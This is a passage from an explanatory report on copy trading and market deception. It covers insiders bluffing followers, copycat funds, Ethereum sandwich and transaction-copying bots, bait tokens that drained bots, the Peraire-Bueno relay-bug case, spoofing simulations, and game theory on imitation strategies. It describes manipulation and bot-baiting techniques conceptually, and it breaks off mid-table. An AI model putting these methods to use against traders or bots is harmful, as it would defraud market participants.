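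A guru lying that often would be easy to detect after 20 or 30 calls. One that reversed only a tenth of its calls would be wrong 26 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, and investors would typically need about 200 calls to consider it as likely to be dishonest as honest. It could also save its lies for the calls with the most money at stake. Portfolios on TraderWagon typically closed within days, probably too soon for followers to collect this much evidence.

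Benabou and Laroque conclude that regulators may need to restrict insiders' own trading when nobody can easily check whether the insiders are telling the truth. Gelsomini finds that publishing the trades instead of restricting them does not stop manipulation in the small-trader model. A trade commits money, unlike an announcement, but the trader can still use real trades to mislead.

In that model, no single trade is large enough to move the price, but publishing it can. If the trader expects to have private information only once, it would use any influence to deceive, so the market ignores its reports. If it expects to have information again and cares enough about future profits, it trades honestly whenever it is informed. When it has no information, a trader that is rarely informed may buy or sell at random, publish the trade, and reverse it once the price has moved. A trader that is often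 informed has more credibility to lose, so it stays out of the market at those times. Followers may therefore be at greater risk from a leader who is occasionally informed than from one who is often informed, such as a company's chief executive.

### How automatic copying changes the incentive

The market makers in these models protect themselves by discounting published orders as half noise, or as possible bluffs, when they set the price. A program that copies every trade does not discount them. None of the models includes such a program, but one is easy to add to the two-round example.

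Suppose the program copies the insider's published order, share for share, in the second round, and market makers do not expect it to. The insider again knows that the share is worth $110. If the insider buys 707 shares first, the program's purchase makes the insider's second purchase more expensive, and the insider's total profit falls from $7,071 to $5,745. If the insider sells 707 shares first, the program sells too, just as the insider wants to buy, and the insider's total profit rises to $12,816. The program sells its 707 shares at $101.25 each and gives up $6,187 of value.

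The insider now prefers misleading orders to honest ones. It makes $5,745 more by deceiving the program than by making no first trade, and a larger false sale would earn it even more. In practice, the insider's capital and any cap on the program's orders would limit the gain.

If market makers expected the program's orders, they would ignore them, because copied orders contain no new information. The insider would again make $7,071, whatever it did first. The program would break even on average, before fees, because the price would already reflect the published order. The follower's safety therefore depends partly on whether others in the market anticipate its orders. On pump.fun, a bonding curve sets the price instead of a person, and it responds to copied and informed orders in the same way.

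### What funds earn by copying published holdings

A copycat fund buys the stocks another fund reports owning. It saves the cost of research but trades later, so its investors do better only if its lower fees outweigh the returns lost to the delay. Suppose a fund's stocks return 9 percent a year and it charges 1.5 percent, leaving its investors 7.5 percent. A copycat that loses one percentage point by trading late and charges 0.3 percent would leave its investors 7.7 percent, even though its stocks returned only 8 percent.

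The evidence suggests that the two roughly balance. According to Lew and Teo's *Confidential Treatment Requests* (2012), Frank and colleagues (2004) found no statistically significant difference between the after-expense returns of copycat funds and those of the funds they copied, and the copycats may even have done better. Wang and Verbeek later found that copycats became more successful relative to the funds they copied after 2004, when the SEC began requiring funds to publish their holdings every quarter instead of twice a year. This is what one would expect if delay costs followers money.

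These results look very different from those for meme coins or Hyperliquid, where a follower could miss most of the gain by waiting one second. When a fund buys shares because it expects a company to do well over several years, others have plenty of time to buy them too. How much a delay matters therefore depends on how long the leader's reason for buying will last. A follower could reasonably copy a long-term investor from a weeks-old report, but it should expect to gain nothing from copying a fast trader that way.

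Copycats can still cost the leader money. If it is partway through buying a large stake, their purchases raise the price of the remaining shares. Lew and Teo also note that the wider market may suffer, because managers who cannot keep the benefit of their research may do less of it.

### How managers keep their holdings secret

A manager can ask the SEC to keep particular holdings confidential, usually for up to a year. The manager must describe a specific, continuing plan to buy or sell, and show that publication would reveal the plan and harm the fund, for example by attracting copycats or front-runners. If the SEC refuses, the manager must publish the holdings within six business days. The SEC introduced these conditions in 1998 to stop managers from using such requests to manipulate the market.

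In 2011 Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, was buying a 5.5 percent stake in IBM for about $10 billion. The SEC let it delay disclosing the purchase by a quarter, which probably made the stake cheaper. But hiding an entire strategy is hard. In 2007 the hedge-fund firm D. E. Shaw asked to keep its whole portfolio secret. The SEC refused, and the firm had to publish all $79 billion.

Lew and Teo describe research by Agarwal and colleagues on requests to keep holdings confidential made between 1999 and 2007, of which the SEC denied 17.4 percent. The average hidden holding was 1.25 percent of a company's shares, compared with 0.68 percent for normally disclosed holdings. The hidden holdings also performed better. When the SEC quickly refused a request and forced a hedge fund to publish, the share price tended to rise, which suggests that the fund had information that other investors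 lacked. Aragon and colleagues likewise found that hedge funds' confidential holdings did better.

Followers who rely on public reports may therefore miss some of a portfolio's best ideas. But Cao (2011) found that some firms with poor recent results instead used confidential treatment to hide sales of stocks that had done badly.

In Lew and Teo's model, a manager who asks the SEC to delay publication of a trade must report what it thinks the share is worth, and must trade consistently with that figure if the SEC agrees. Because a refusal would make the trade public, the manager deliberately reports an inaccurate figure, much as the insider in the earlier model adds random trades. If the SEC then agrees to the delay, a manager who thinks a share is worth $20 but has reported $30 would have to keep buying at $25 and expect to lose money. In the model, asking for secrecy is profitable only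 if the chance of approval is above about 36 percent. The SEC had refused 72.3 percent of Berkshire's 65 requests, so the model implies that an investor with this record would do better not to ask, although a stake as large as the one in IBM might justify the risk.

### Whom delay protects

Delay mainly protects the leader. A manager who buys on 1 July does not have to reveal the holding until 14 November, and can usually finish buying before any copycat starts. Insiders in France typically took 14 days to report their trades, compared with seven in Belgium and five in Italy. Gelsomini points out that a longer delay also removes the reason to add random trades, because a large trader can split its order into small pieces and complete it before reporting. A follower may therefore have to accept older reports to avoid the noise from random trades.

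Reporting delays can also protect followers from bait. A leader who wants to sell to people who copy its Form 13F has to hold the shares at the end of the quarter and, if it reports at the deadline, for another 45 days. It risks a fall in the price during that time, whereas a leader on pump.fun can sell within seconds. Many followers also read the same report and can compare it with the current price before they buy.

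But the delay also hides when the leader sells. Suppose a manager publishes its September holdings on 14 November, copycats buy that day, and the manager sells to them. The manager need not disclose the sale until its next report, due on 14 February. By then, followers who were waiting to copy the sale would have held the shares for three months after the manager sold. The manager would not have to lie, because the November report was accurate for the date it covered.

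The profit would still depend on price impact, so this is more likely to work with a small company's shares than with IBM's. The studies that Lew and Teo describe measure how copycats and hidden holdings performed, but do not test whether managers time their sales in this way. An investigator could look for it by comparing managers' trading records with their filing dates, but Form 13F gives only the holdings at the end of each quarter.

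## Orders placed to deceive trading bots

Unlike people who copy a fund's Form 13F, who may learn of a purchase months later, trading bots on some blockchains react to purchases before they happen. A new transaction on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, usually waits in a public queue for several seconds before a participant called a validator adds it to a block. Anyone can read the queue, so a bot can act on a transaction before it is final. A sender who knows this may send a transaction only to make a bot react.

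### Trading around a pending purchase

In a sandwich attack, a bot detects that someone is about to buy a token, buys the token first, and sells after the other person's purchase pushes up the price. Many Ethereum exchanges use the same kind of pricing formula as pump.fun, so the earlier example applies with ETH, Ethereum's currency, in place of SOL. Someone buying 100 tokens would normally pay 3.33 ETH. If a bot buys 100 first, that person pays 4.17 ETH. The bot then sells its tokens for 0.83 ETH more than it paid, and before fees this profit equals the extra amount the other buyer paid.

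The bot profits in the same way as a leader who front-runs its followers, except that the other buyer isn't copying the bot and would have bought anyway. Buyers can limit their losses by setting a maximum price. If the buyer in the example refused to pay more than 5 percent extra, the bot could buy only about 23 tokens before the buyer did and would make 0.17 ETH.

*Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* (Torpey, 2026) cites research linking a single bot, Jaredfromsubway, to about 70 percent of sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025.

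### Copying a transaction before it is final

A bot can also copy a pending transaction. If a token costs $100 on one exchange and $110 on another, a trader might send a transaction that buys on the first and sells on the second. A bot that sees it can send the same transaction from its own address and pay a higher fee to go first. The bot makes the $10, and the price gap has closed by the time the trader's transaction goes through.

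Traders responded by putting their strategies in smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain, that obey only their owner's address. Qin, Livshits and colleagues (2023), in *The Blockchain Imitation Game*, built a program called APE to test whether a bot could get around this. It works in four steps:

1. APE runs the pending transaction on a private copy of the blockchain, recording each step and who ends up with the money.
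2. It runs the transaction again from its own address and finds the checks that make the copy fail.
3. It writes a new version of the trader's contract without those checks, and redirects the money to itself.
4. It tests whether the copy would make a profit after fees, and gives up if not.

APE does not need to determine why a transaction is profitable. Qin and colleagues ran it on every transaction on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a rival blockchain, from August 2021 to July 2022. The table separates transactions that a bot could copy just by changing the address from those that required a new contract.

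| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions examined | 431 million | 2.37 billion |
| Copied by changing the address | 43,979 | 516,128 |
| Profit from these | $13.9 million | $13.3 million |
| Copied with a new contract | 26,127 | 52,799 |
| Profit from these | $135.1 million | $29.5 million |

The total comes to about $192 million, although a bot could have profitably copied only about one Ethereum transaction in 6,000. About half of the Ethereum profit came from 29 transactions that exploited a known flaw to take money from a smart contract. Another $28.6 million came from one badly written contract that let anyone redirect its deposits. Ordinary trading was worth much less. Of the 100 most profitable Ethereum transactions to copy, 55 were trades on price gaps or forced sales of borrowers' collateral, and copying them would have earned $8.7 million.

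These profits come from a simulation in which the copier produces the blocks, sees every pending transaction and can always put its own first. The simulation also leaves out rivals running the same program, who would bid up the fees. The speed is more certain, because Qin and colleagues measured it in a 26-day live test, although they did not send any of the copies. APE took an average of 0.07 seconds to prepare a copy, and 99.7 percent of its copies on Ethereum were ready before the next block arrived.

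This kind of copying reverses the imitation penalty, because the bot trades before the person it copies and can take the whole profit. That person therefore has good reason to hide the trade. The Ethereum data include 12 transactions whose senders said they were rescuing money from a flawed contract, and 10 of these had apparently gone privately to block producers instead of through the public queue.

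Traders can also split a transaction into parts that aren't worth copying on their own, but they then risk completing only some of the parts. Qin and colleagues suggest that block producers could copy a theft in progress, get the money first and return it to the victim.

### How people have baited the bots

A sandwich bot looks for pending purchases that it can profit from, so someone can take its money by submitting a purchase that only appears to offer a profit. In March 2021 a trader did this by creating a token called Salmonella. It looked like any other token to most software, but buyers other than its creator received only a tenth of the amount shown in the transaction's records. The creator set up a market for the token and submitted purchases as bait. Bots bought first, paying the full price in ETH for tokens worth much less.

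According to CoinDesk's *Bad Sandwich* (2021), the trader made about 130 ETH, then worth $250,000, from a sandwich bot run by Ethermine, a group that produced Ethereum blocks. Smaller bots lost money too. The trick became much less effective within days, as the bots' owners learned to detect such tokens. A bot could have avoided the loss by checking its actual balance in a trial run instead of relying on the token's own records.

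Jaredfromsubway fell into a slower trap in June 2026. Citing the security company Blockaid, Torpey reports that an attacker spent several weeks creating 66 counterfeit tokens, some resembling well-known ones, and fake markets where trading them seemed profitable. To trade there, the bot had to give the attacker's contracts permission to move its tokens. The first contracts used up each permission immediately, so granting it looked harmless. Later contracts left some of the permission unused, and the attacker used what remained to take about $7.5 million in genuine tokens.

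The Salmonella bots lost only what they paid for the bait. Jaredfromsubway lost far more because the permissions also covered money it had not put into the bait trades. A bot that reacts to strangers' orders can therefore lose a lot even if each trade is small.

### Reacting to an order instead of a reputation

Followers of a ranked leader can check its history before copying it, but these bots react to an order no matter who sent it. An account that has never traded before can therefore send convincing bait. Salmonella's creator needed no winning record, subscribers or place on a leaderboard.

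Bait can also be much cheaper when it is a pending order. Followers usually copy completed trades, so a leader has to risk some money to mislead them. Even ranked wallets that make sybil purchases take this risk, as do insiders who add random trades because they must disclose their trading. But someone who sends a pending purchase can often cancel it before it goes through, as Salmonella's creator did when a bait purchase seemed likely to execute.

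The prospect of losing future fees doesn't deter the anonymous sender of a single order either, because that sender has no followers to lose. The bots' main protection is to examine the trade, including what they would receive and what permissions they would give. The attack on Jaredfromsubway shows that even this may fail if a bot takes a series of harmless trades as evidence that the next one is safe.

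### The Peraire-Bueno case

In April 2023 the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno took about $25 million from the owners of three trading bots. DL News' *Court dispatch* gives the prosecutors' account of the scheme. The brothers set up more than a dozen validators and waited until Ethereum chose one of them to add a block. They then sent bait transactions that appeared to be purchases of rarely traded tokens. The bots spent $25 million on the same tokens, expecting to sell them at a higher price once the brothers' purchases went through.

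Sandwich bots normally protect themselves by bundling their trades with the purchase they are targeting, so that either all the trades go through or none do. They also rely on a system called MEV-Boost, which connects validators with specialists who assemble blocks. An intermediary called a relay keeps a block's transactions secret until the validator has signed a commitment to the block, when it should be too late to change it.

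The brothers sent the relay an invalid signature, and a bug caused it to reveal the transactions anyway. They could then replace their bait purchases with sales, so that the bots' purchases went through with the brothers as the sellers. The bots were left with tokens that hardly anyone wanted, and the brothers had the $25 million. The Salmonella bots could have detected that their trade was bad, but these bots lost money because the brothers changed the block after the bots had committed to it.

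A grand jury indicted the brothers in May 2024 on charges including wire fraud (obtaining money by deception through electronic communications) and conspiracy to launder money. Okoth (2025) reported that the trial ended on 7 November 2025, after 18 days, when Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial because the jury could not agree. Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* quotes a note from the jurors to the judge: "Some cried. Many have not slept." Prosecutors wanted a second trial, while the brothers asked Clarke to acquit them.

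### Whether misleading a bot is fraud

At a hearing in early 2026, the two sides disagreed about whether a pending transaction is a promise. Prosecutors argued that the brothers had deceived the bots by offering to buy and then selling, and had deceived the relay with a false signature. The bots' owners testified that they would not have allowed the trades if they had known what would happen. Prosecutors conceded that MEV-Boost had no terms of service, but pointed out that its published specifications described a system designed to stop validators from changing blocks. Its developers also fixed the bug within 24 hours, which suggests that they did not consider this an acceptable use of the software.

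The defence replied that nothing in the bait transactions guaranteed that they would go through, or in what order. Ethereum had penalised the brothers financially for the invalid signature, and Clarke asked whether the penalty worked like a rule. James's lawyer called it only a disincentive. He compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who had used a design flaw in Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading and lending service, to borrow millions of dollars against nearly worthless collateral. A judge had acquitted Eisenberg of fraud in 2025, partly because Mango Markets had no terms forbidding what he did. Prosecutors considered that case different and had appealed.

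Two advocacy groups supported the defence. Coin Center (2025) objected to the idea that a validator commits fraud by failing to behave as an "honest validator" should. It argued that validators routinely compete aggressively, that not every loss is a legal injury, and that people need fair notice of what the law forbids. The DeFi Education Fund (2025) also filed a brief asking for an acquittal.

Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports that she found prosecutors had not proved any material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement important enough to influence the person who received it. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The false signature did not meet the test either. *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the falsified parts of the signed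 message did not affect how the relay behaved.

The acquittal is probably final. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had already convicted him.

The ruling does not make baiting bots legal in general. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke as saying that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". She also relied on the fact that the trades were not made on a regulated market with rules against such conduct. Copy-trading platforms usually have terms of use, so a leader that misled its followers' software on one would have a weaker defence, but prosecutors would still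 have to identify a false statement.

The defence has a good argument that the bait was not fraud, because traders change their minds and cancel orders all the time, and treating every order as a promise to trade would make much ordinary behaviour fraudulent. It is harder to defend the brothers' use of a bug to alter a block that others had been told they could rely on. But that looks more like tampering with a computer system than telling the kind of lie the fraud charges required.

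### Spoofing in a simulated market

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can accept them, to make other traders think that demand or supply is greater than it is. The United States banned it on regulated markets in 2010. In 2015 prosecutors accused the trader Navinder Singh Sarao of placing about $200 million of orders that suggested the market would fall, and of changing or replacing them 19,000 times before cancelling them.

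Spoofing is hard to prove because almost everyone cancels orders. One study found that traders on the Nasdaq exchange cancelled 95 percent of limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price. Half of all orders there lasted less than a second. A simulation avoids this problem because its designers know which orders are fake. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman (2017) simulated traders buying and selling a single asset through an order book.

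Each trader arrives at random times, gets a rough estimate of the asset's value and places an order for one unit. "Zero intelligence" traders decide their prices from their own valuation, with a random adjustment. They will accept a good enough offer if they see one, but they do not learn from other people's orders. "Heuristic belief learning" traders also study recent orders in the book to judge which prices are likely to succeed. For a bid at price P, they calculate:

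**chance of success = S / (S + R)**

S is the number of recent successful bids at or below P, plus the number of offers to sell at or below P. R is the number of unsuccessful bids at or above P, because a bid at P will probably fail if higher bids have failed. The trader then picks the price with the largest expected gain, which is the gain if the bid succeeds multiplied by the chance of success.

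Suppose a learning trader thinks the asset is worth $100 and is choosing between bidding $96 and $98. A spoofer then adds enough fake bids at $97 to raise the number of unsuccessful bids at or above $96 from 5 to 20.

| | Bid $96 | Bid $98 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain if the bid succeeds | $4 | $2 |
| Chance before the fake bids | 5 / (5 + 5) = 50% | 8 / (8 + 2) = 80% |
| Expected gain before | $2.00 | $1.60 |
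| Chance after the fake bids | 5 / (5 + 20) = 20% | 8 / (8 + 2) = 80% |
| Expected gain after | $0.80 | $1.60 |

The trader would have bid $96 but now bids $98. Nobody has learned anything new about the asset. The fake bids raised the price only because this trader was paying attention to them.

The spoofer in the simulation keeps a very large bid just below the best genuine one and moves it instantly if the best bid changes. Sellers accept the best bid first, so they never reach the fake one. A real spoofer takes some risk that another trader will accept a fake order before the spoofer can cancel it, so spoofing is safer in the simulation than in practice.

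### Why learning can still be worthwhile

Wang and Wellman tested nine types of market, running each combination of strategies 20,000 times to find the equilibria. Without a spoofer, at least some traders in most of these markets chose to learn from the order book. The learners made prices more accurate and increased the traders' total gains.

When the researchers added a spoofer and kept everyone's strategy the same, prices rose if enough traders were learning, and gains shifted between the learners and the others. They then let traders change strategies in response. Fewer chose to learn, and total gains generally fell, but some learners remained in most markets.

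Traders may keep learning from the order book despite spoofing because most orders in it are still genuine. If reading the book earns a trader an extra $5 on average and fake orders cost it $2, the trader is still $3 better off than if it ignored the book. Copying a leader who is usually honest can also leave a bot better off, even if the leader sometimes deceives it. But as long as some traders keep learning from the book, the spoofer has a reason to continue, so Wang and Wellman conclude that spoofing will not disappear by itself. Their learners could not try to recognise fake orders, though a more sophisticated bot might.

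*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) simulated a market with 1,000 traders who did not use the order book to predict prices and 10 fast traders who did. Spoofing was profitable, and it caused the 10 fast traders to lose money. Larger fake orders hurt them more, up to a limit.

An algorithm may also learn to spoof without being told to. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) found in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that this can happen with any type of learning algorithm, and that conditions on Nasdaq are suitable for it. In their model, the manipulation comes from a sequence of actions that are not individually manipulative. This is a problem for the American ban, which applies only if someone intended to cancel the order, because the program's owner may never have intended to.

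### Hiding part of the order book

*A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) proposes hiding the best few prices on each side of the order book from everyone. Suppose the genuine bids are at $99, $98, $97 and $96, and prices move in steps of $1. In an ordinary market, a spoofer can put its fake bid at $98, just behind the best one. If the exchange hides the best two prices, nobody would see a fake bid at $98, so the spoofer puts it at $96, just behind the highest visible bid. The fake bid is then further from the prices at which people are trading, and has less influence on them.

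The researchers tested this with 64 ordinary traders and one manipulator. The manipulator bought the asset cheaply, placed fake bids for 200 units to raise the price, and then sold what it had bought. To measure the effect of the fake bids, the researchers ran each market twice with the same traders, arrival times and valuations. The manipulator placed fake bids in only one of the two runs. They repeated this at least 10,000 times for each equilibrium.

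The fake bids clearly raised prices when the full order book was visible, and hiding part of the book greatly reduced the increase. But the increase was small even with the full book visible. In the market for which Wang and colleagues chart it, the average rise was no more than about 10 on a price of around 100,000, or 0.01 percent. A manipulator would therefore need to trade large amounts or repeat the trick many times to make much money.

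Hiding prices also deprives honest traders of useful information. Learning generally remained competitive when the exchange hid one or two prices on each side. When it hid more, the share of traders who learned could fall sharply, and total gains fell. The loss was worst when the asset's value changed quickly, because hidden orders could be out of date by the time they became visible. Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in markets where the value changes moderately.

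A manipulator could try to find the hidden prices by placing real orders and seeing which ones succeed. When the researchers tested this, it cost more than it earned. Another proposal is to charge for cancelling orders. Critics argue that this would discourage honest traders who keep offers open for others, and could slow a market's recovery from a crash.

Ethereum users can hide a transaction from bots by sending it privately instead of through the public queue, and developers are working on ways to encrypt the queue itself. Bots cannot copy or sandwich a transaction they cannot see, and nobody can use it as bait. The sender still has to trust whoever holds the transaction before it is final. The Peraire-Bueno brothers got private transactions from a relay that was supposed to keep them secret.

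## People playing against programs that imitate

In a large experiment with five kinds of program, people beat every kind except the one that imitated its opponent. This is surprising because an imitator is as predictable as the baited bots, which lost money when other people predicted what they would do.

### A market game against five programs

*Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008) had each participant run a firm whose only rival was a computer program. In each of 40 rounds, both firms chose how many units to make without seeing the other's choice. Each unit cost 1 to make, and the price was 109 minus the two firms' total output, with a minimum of zero. If both made 36 units, the price would be 37 and each would earn 1,296. Neither could then earn more by changing only its own quantity.

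The experiment had 681 players, and replays added another 580 games. Most people played online, where the only reward was a place on a public high-score list. Fifty played in a laboratory in Bonn, where they earned an average of €10.17 for two games that took about half an hour. After each round, players saw both firms' quantities and profits. They knew that the program followed a fixed rule but not which one.

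The table gives the average quantities in the main online version and in the laboratory. Both firms sell at the same price, so the firm that makes more units earns more profit, as long as the price is above cost.

| Program's rule | Person, online | Program, online | Person, lab | Program, lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response: choose the most profitable quantity against the person's last choice | 52.0 | 27.8 | 48.7 | 29.3 |
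| Fictitious play: choose the most profitable quantity against all the person's past choices | 46.1 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Trial and error: keep moving in one direction while profit rises, otherwise turn back | 49.0 | 32.1 | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| Reinforcement: favour quantities that earned more in the past | 47.5 | 35.7 | 42.8 | 37.6 |
| Imitation: repeat whichever firm's quantity earned more last round | 46.4 | 48.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 |

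On average, people earned more than each of the first four programs. The best-response program was easy to exploit. If a person makes 54 units, its best reply is 27, which gives the person 1,458 a round and the program 729. One player made 55 units in each of the 40 rounds. Another, who commented afterwards "tricked him", repeated a cycle of roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Making 108 units lost a little money but led the program to make nothing in the next round. The cycle earned about 1,520 a round, and the best possible cycle of this kind earns 1,522.

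Nobody found a similar trick against the imitator. First-time players earned less than half as much against it as against the best-response, fictitious-play or trial-and-error programs, and even the best of them averaged less than 1,296 a round. The imitator was also the only program that earned more than its human opponents. A programming error had made it slightly less aggressive than the researchers intended, which should have helped its opponents.

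### Why the imitator was hard to beat

Suppose the program makes 40 units and the person makes 54. The price is 15 and each unit costs 1 to make, so the profit is 14 per unit, or 756 for the person and 560 for the program. The program then copies the person's output because it earned more. Both now make 54 units, the price falls to 1, and neither earns any profit.

Once the program is making 54 units, the person can't get ahead again. If the person made 40 units, the person would earn 560 and the program 756, so the program would stay at 54. If the person made 60, the price would fall to zero, and the person would lose 60 while the program lost 54. The person's most profitable reply to 54 is 27 units, which earns the person 729 a round and the program twice that.

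The person would have earned more by not outdoing the program. Against a program that makes 40 units, the best choice is 34, which earns 1,156. The program earns 1,360, so it keeps making 40. Outdoing it in one round therefore makes every later round worse for the person. The researchers also added small random changes to the program's choices, which tend to push both firms towards 54 units over time. Consistent with this, the profits of both the people and the program fell as the game went on.

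### The rule "imitate if better" and the money pump

Three of the researchers, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), then asked in *Unbeatable imitation* how far this result extends beyond one market game. They study a rule they call "imitate if better". The imitator copies its opponent's last action if the opponent earned strictly more in that round, and otherwise repeats its own. The opponent is in effect the leader, and in the theory it has every advantage, including unlimited patience and exact knowledge of what the imitator will do next.

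The theory covers games with two players who have the same actions and the same payoffs. If π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y, the leader's advantage in a round is:

**Δ(x, y) = π(x, y) − π(y, x)**

The relative-payoff game replaces each payoff in the original game with this difference. A money pump lets the leader increase its total advantage without limit by playing long enough.

Rock-paper-scissors has one. The winner of each round gains 1 and the loser loses 1.

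| Round | Imitator | Leader | Leader's total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 2 |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | 4 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | 6 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | 8 |

The imitator always plays the move that would have won the previous round, so the leader plays the move that beats it. The imitator loses all 100 rounds. A player who chose at random would break even on average because the leader could not predict its moves.

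Duersch and colleagues prove that, when the number of actions is finite, a money pump exists if and only if the relative-payoff game contains a rock-paper-scissors structure. Such a structure is a set of actions in which each one loses to another in the set. The set can have more than three actions, and the wins can differ in size.

If such a set exists and the imitator starts inside it, the leader can always choose the action that beats the imitator's next move, and the imitator will then copy that action. To prove the converse, suppose the leader keeps winning forever. Because the number of actions is finite, the leader eventually returns to one it has used before. The imitator changes its action only after losing, so each action in this loop must have beaten the one before it, and together they form a rock-paper-scissors structure.

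Whether a leader can exploit an imitator can depend on what the imitator does after a tie. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (2012), by the same three economists, describes two shops that sell an identical product, which costs them, say, $10 to supply. The imitator charges $10 and makes no profit. The leader charges $15, sells nothing and also makes no profit. An imitator that copies after a tie would raise its price to $15. The leader could then take every customer by charging $14, then $13 once the imitator had copied the $14 price, and so on down to $10, where the cycle could begin again. An imitator that copies only when the leader has earned more would stay at $10.

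### A limit on what the imitator can lose

Without a money pump, the leader's advantage has a limit, but that limit could still be high. *Once Beaten, Never Again* proves that in many games, including every such game with only two actions, the leader's total advantage can never exceed the largest difference possible in a single round.

The paper's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve. The table shows a driver's payoffs.

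| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 3 | 1 |
| Go straight | 4 | 0 |

If the imitator starts by swerving, the leader can go straight and get 4 to the imitator's 1, an advantage of 3. The imitator then goes straight in every later round. The leader can go straight too, which gives both nothing, or swerve, which gives it 1 and the imitator 4. The leader's advantage never rises above 3. It would have done better by swerving from the start, because both drivers would then have received 3 in every round.

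The limit holds in what economists call exact potential games. In the symmetric two-player case, each action has a fixed score, f, and the leader's advantage in a round is the difference between the two scores:

**Δ(x, y) = f(x) − f(y)**

The leader wins a round only by choosing an action with a higher score than the imitator's. The imitator then copies that action, so the leader needs one with a still higher score to win again. The gains from these steps add up to the last score minus the imitator's first score. Many small steps therefore gain the leader no more than one large step would.

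In the experiment's market game, making q units scores q × (108 − q), which is what a firm would earn with no rival. Making 40 units scores 2,720, and the highest score is 2,916, for making 54. If the program starts at 40 and makes no random changes, a player can beat it by at most 196 points over the whole game, however many rounds they play. By comparison, a player who makes 54 units against the best-response program gains 729 points on it in every round once it has adjusted.

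This protection is weaker for software that copies the leader regardless of the result, as eToro's does. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (2013), another paper by the same economists, proves that an unconditional copier has the one-round limit only in exact potential games. "Imitate if better" also has it in some others. In the paper's example, action C beats A by 1 and B by 10, while A beats B by 1. A leader who cycles through A, B and C against an unconditional copier loses 1 with A, loses 1 with B and wins 10 with C, coming out 8 ahead every three rounds. An imitator that copies only after a loss would move to C and stay there, since nothing beats C.

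### Being hard to beat is different from doing well

All these results compare the imitator with its opponent, so they don't show that imitation earns much. The imitator beat people, but its own profit fell. The most successful program in the experiment used fictitious play, and its average profit settled above 1,000 a round. An owner who wanted money would have done better with that program, even though people exploited and beat it.

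For the same reason, imitation does not always take over a market. Schipper (2009) showed that imitators earn more than best responders in the same market, and suggested that imitation would spread. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) models firms that choose quantities and can sometimes change the rule they use to choose them. The firms judge each rule by its average past profit and occasionally make mistakes. In the long run, they all use the same rule, which can be either imitation or best response.

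With the payoffs in the laboratory game, best response can replace imitation. Suppose two imitators have each made 54 units and earned nothing for 100 rounds. One switches to best response by mistake, makes 27 units and earns 729. The remaining imitator earns 1,458 in that round, but its average over all 101 rounds is only about 14. Best response looks far better by average past profit, so the second firm may switch too. Once both use best response, they settle at 36 units and earn 1,296 each.

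People may also give up imitation if they play for long enough. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2015), people played a similar market game against one another for 1,200 rounds. They did not know how quantities determined profits, but they could see how much every firm had produced and earned. Within 50 rounds they reached the high quantities expected from imitation. After about 100 rounds they began to produce less, and eventually they produced so little that they were in effect colluding to keep the price high. The 40 rounds of the earlier experiment may therefore have been too few to show how people would eventually treat an imitator.

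### Why followers in copy trading lack this protection

The imitator in the market game chose its quantity at the same time as its opponent, saw true profits and faced only one rival. Copy trading often meets none of these conditions.

The proofs depend on both players earning the same amount when they choose the same action, so that copying the leader removes its advantage. But a follower that trades after the leader usually pays a worse price for the same asset. In the worked example near the beginning, the followers copied the leader exactly and still lost $1,000 to it. The leader could repeat the trade to take another $1,000 each time, a money pump that needs only one action. The "imitate if better" rule would not help, because the leader would have earned more, so the follower would copy it again.

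In *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, Ueda (2025) studies an imitator that copies someone with the same job in a separate game. In Ueda's example, Alice decides how much apple juice her firm makes by copying Bob, who decides how much orange juice the same firm makes. Alice can be sure of doing at least as well as Bob only if each choice earns a fixed amount, whatever other people do. Ueda calls such situations "almost nonsense".

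In one of Ueda's simulations, the imitator and its friend make the same choice in every round, but the friend gains 1 and the imitator loses 1 because their rivals behave differently. Copying the friend can't close this gap. Ueda shows that the imitator can recover by occasionally trying a random action after a loss, provided that one action always earns the maximum. Markets don't meet this condition, because no trade is best at every price. A follower in a market can also be worse off than Alice, because the leader's purchase may raise the price the follower pays.

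The rule also depends on true information about who earned more. Suppose a person in the market game could report false profits. The program produces 40 units, and the person produces none but claims to have earned 3,000. The program earned only 2,720, so it copies the person and produces nothing. The person then produces 54 units, earns 2,916 and reports a loss. The program's profit of zero is higher than the reported loss, so it keeps producing nothing, and the person can go on earning 2,916 every round. A copy-trading leader can similarly mislead followers by faking winning trades or hiding its gains in another account.

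Adding a third player can create a money pump. In the 2010 version of *Unbeatable Imitation*, Duersch and colleagues describe a market with one imitator and two leaders who work together. The price is 100 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make.

| Round | Imitator makes | Leader A makes | Leader B makes | Imitator earns | Leaders earn together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 2,025 |
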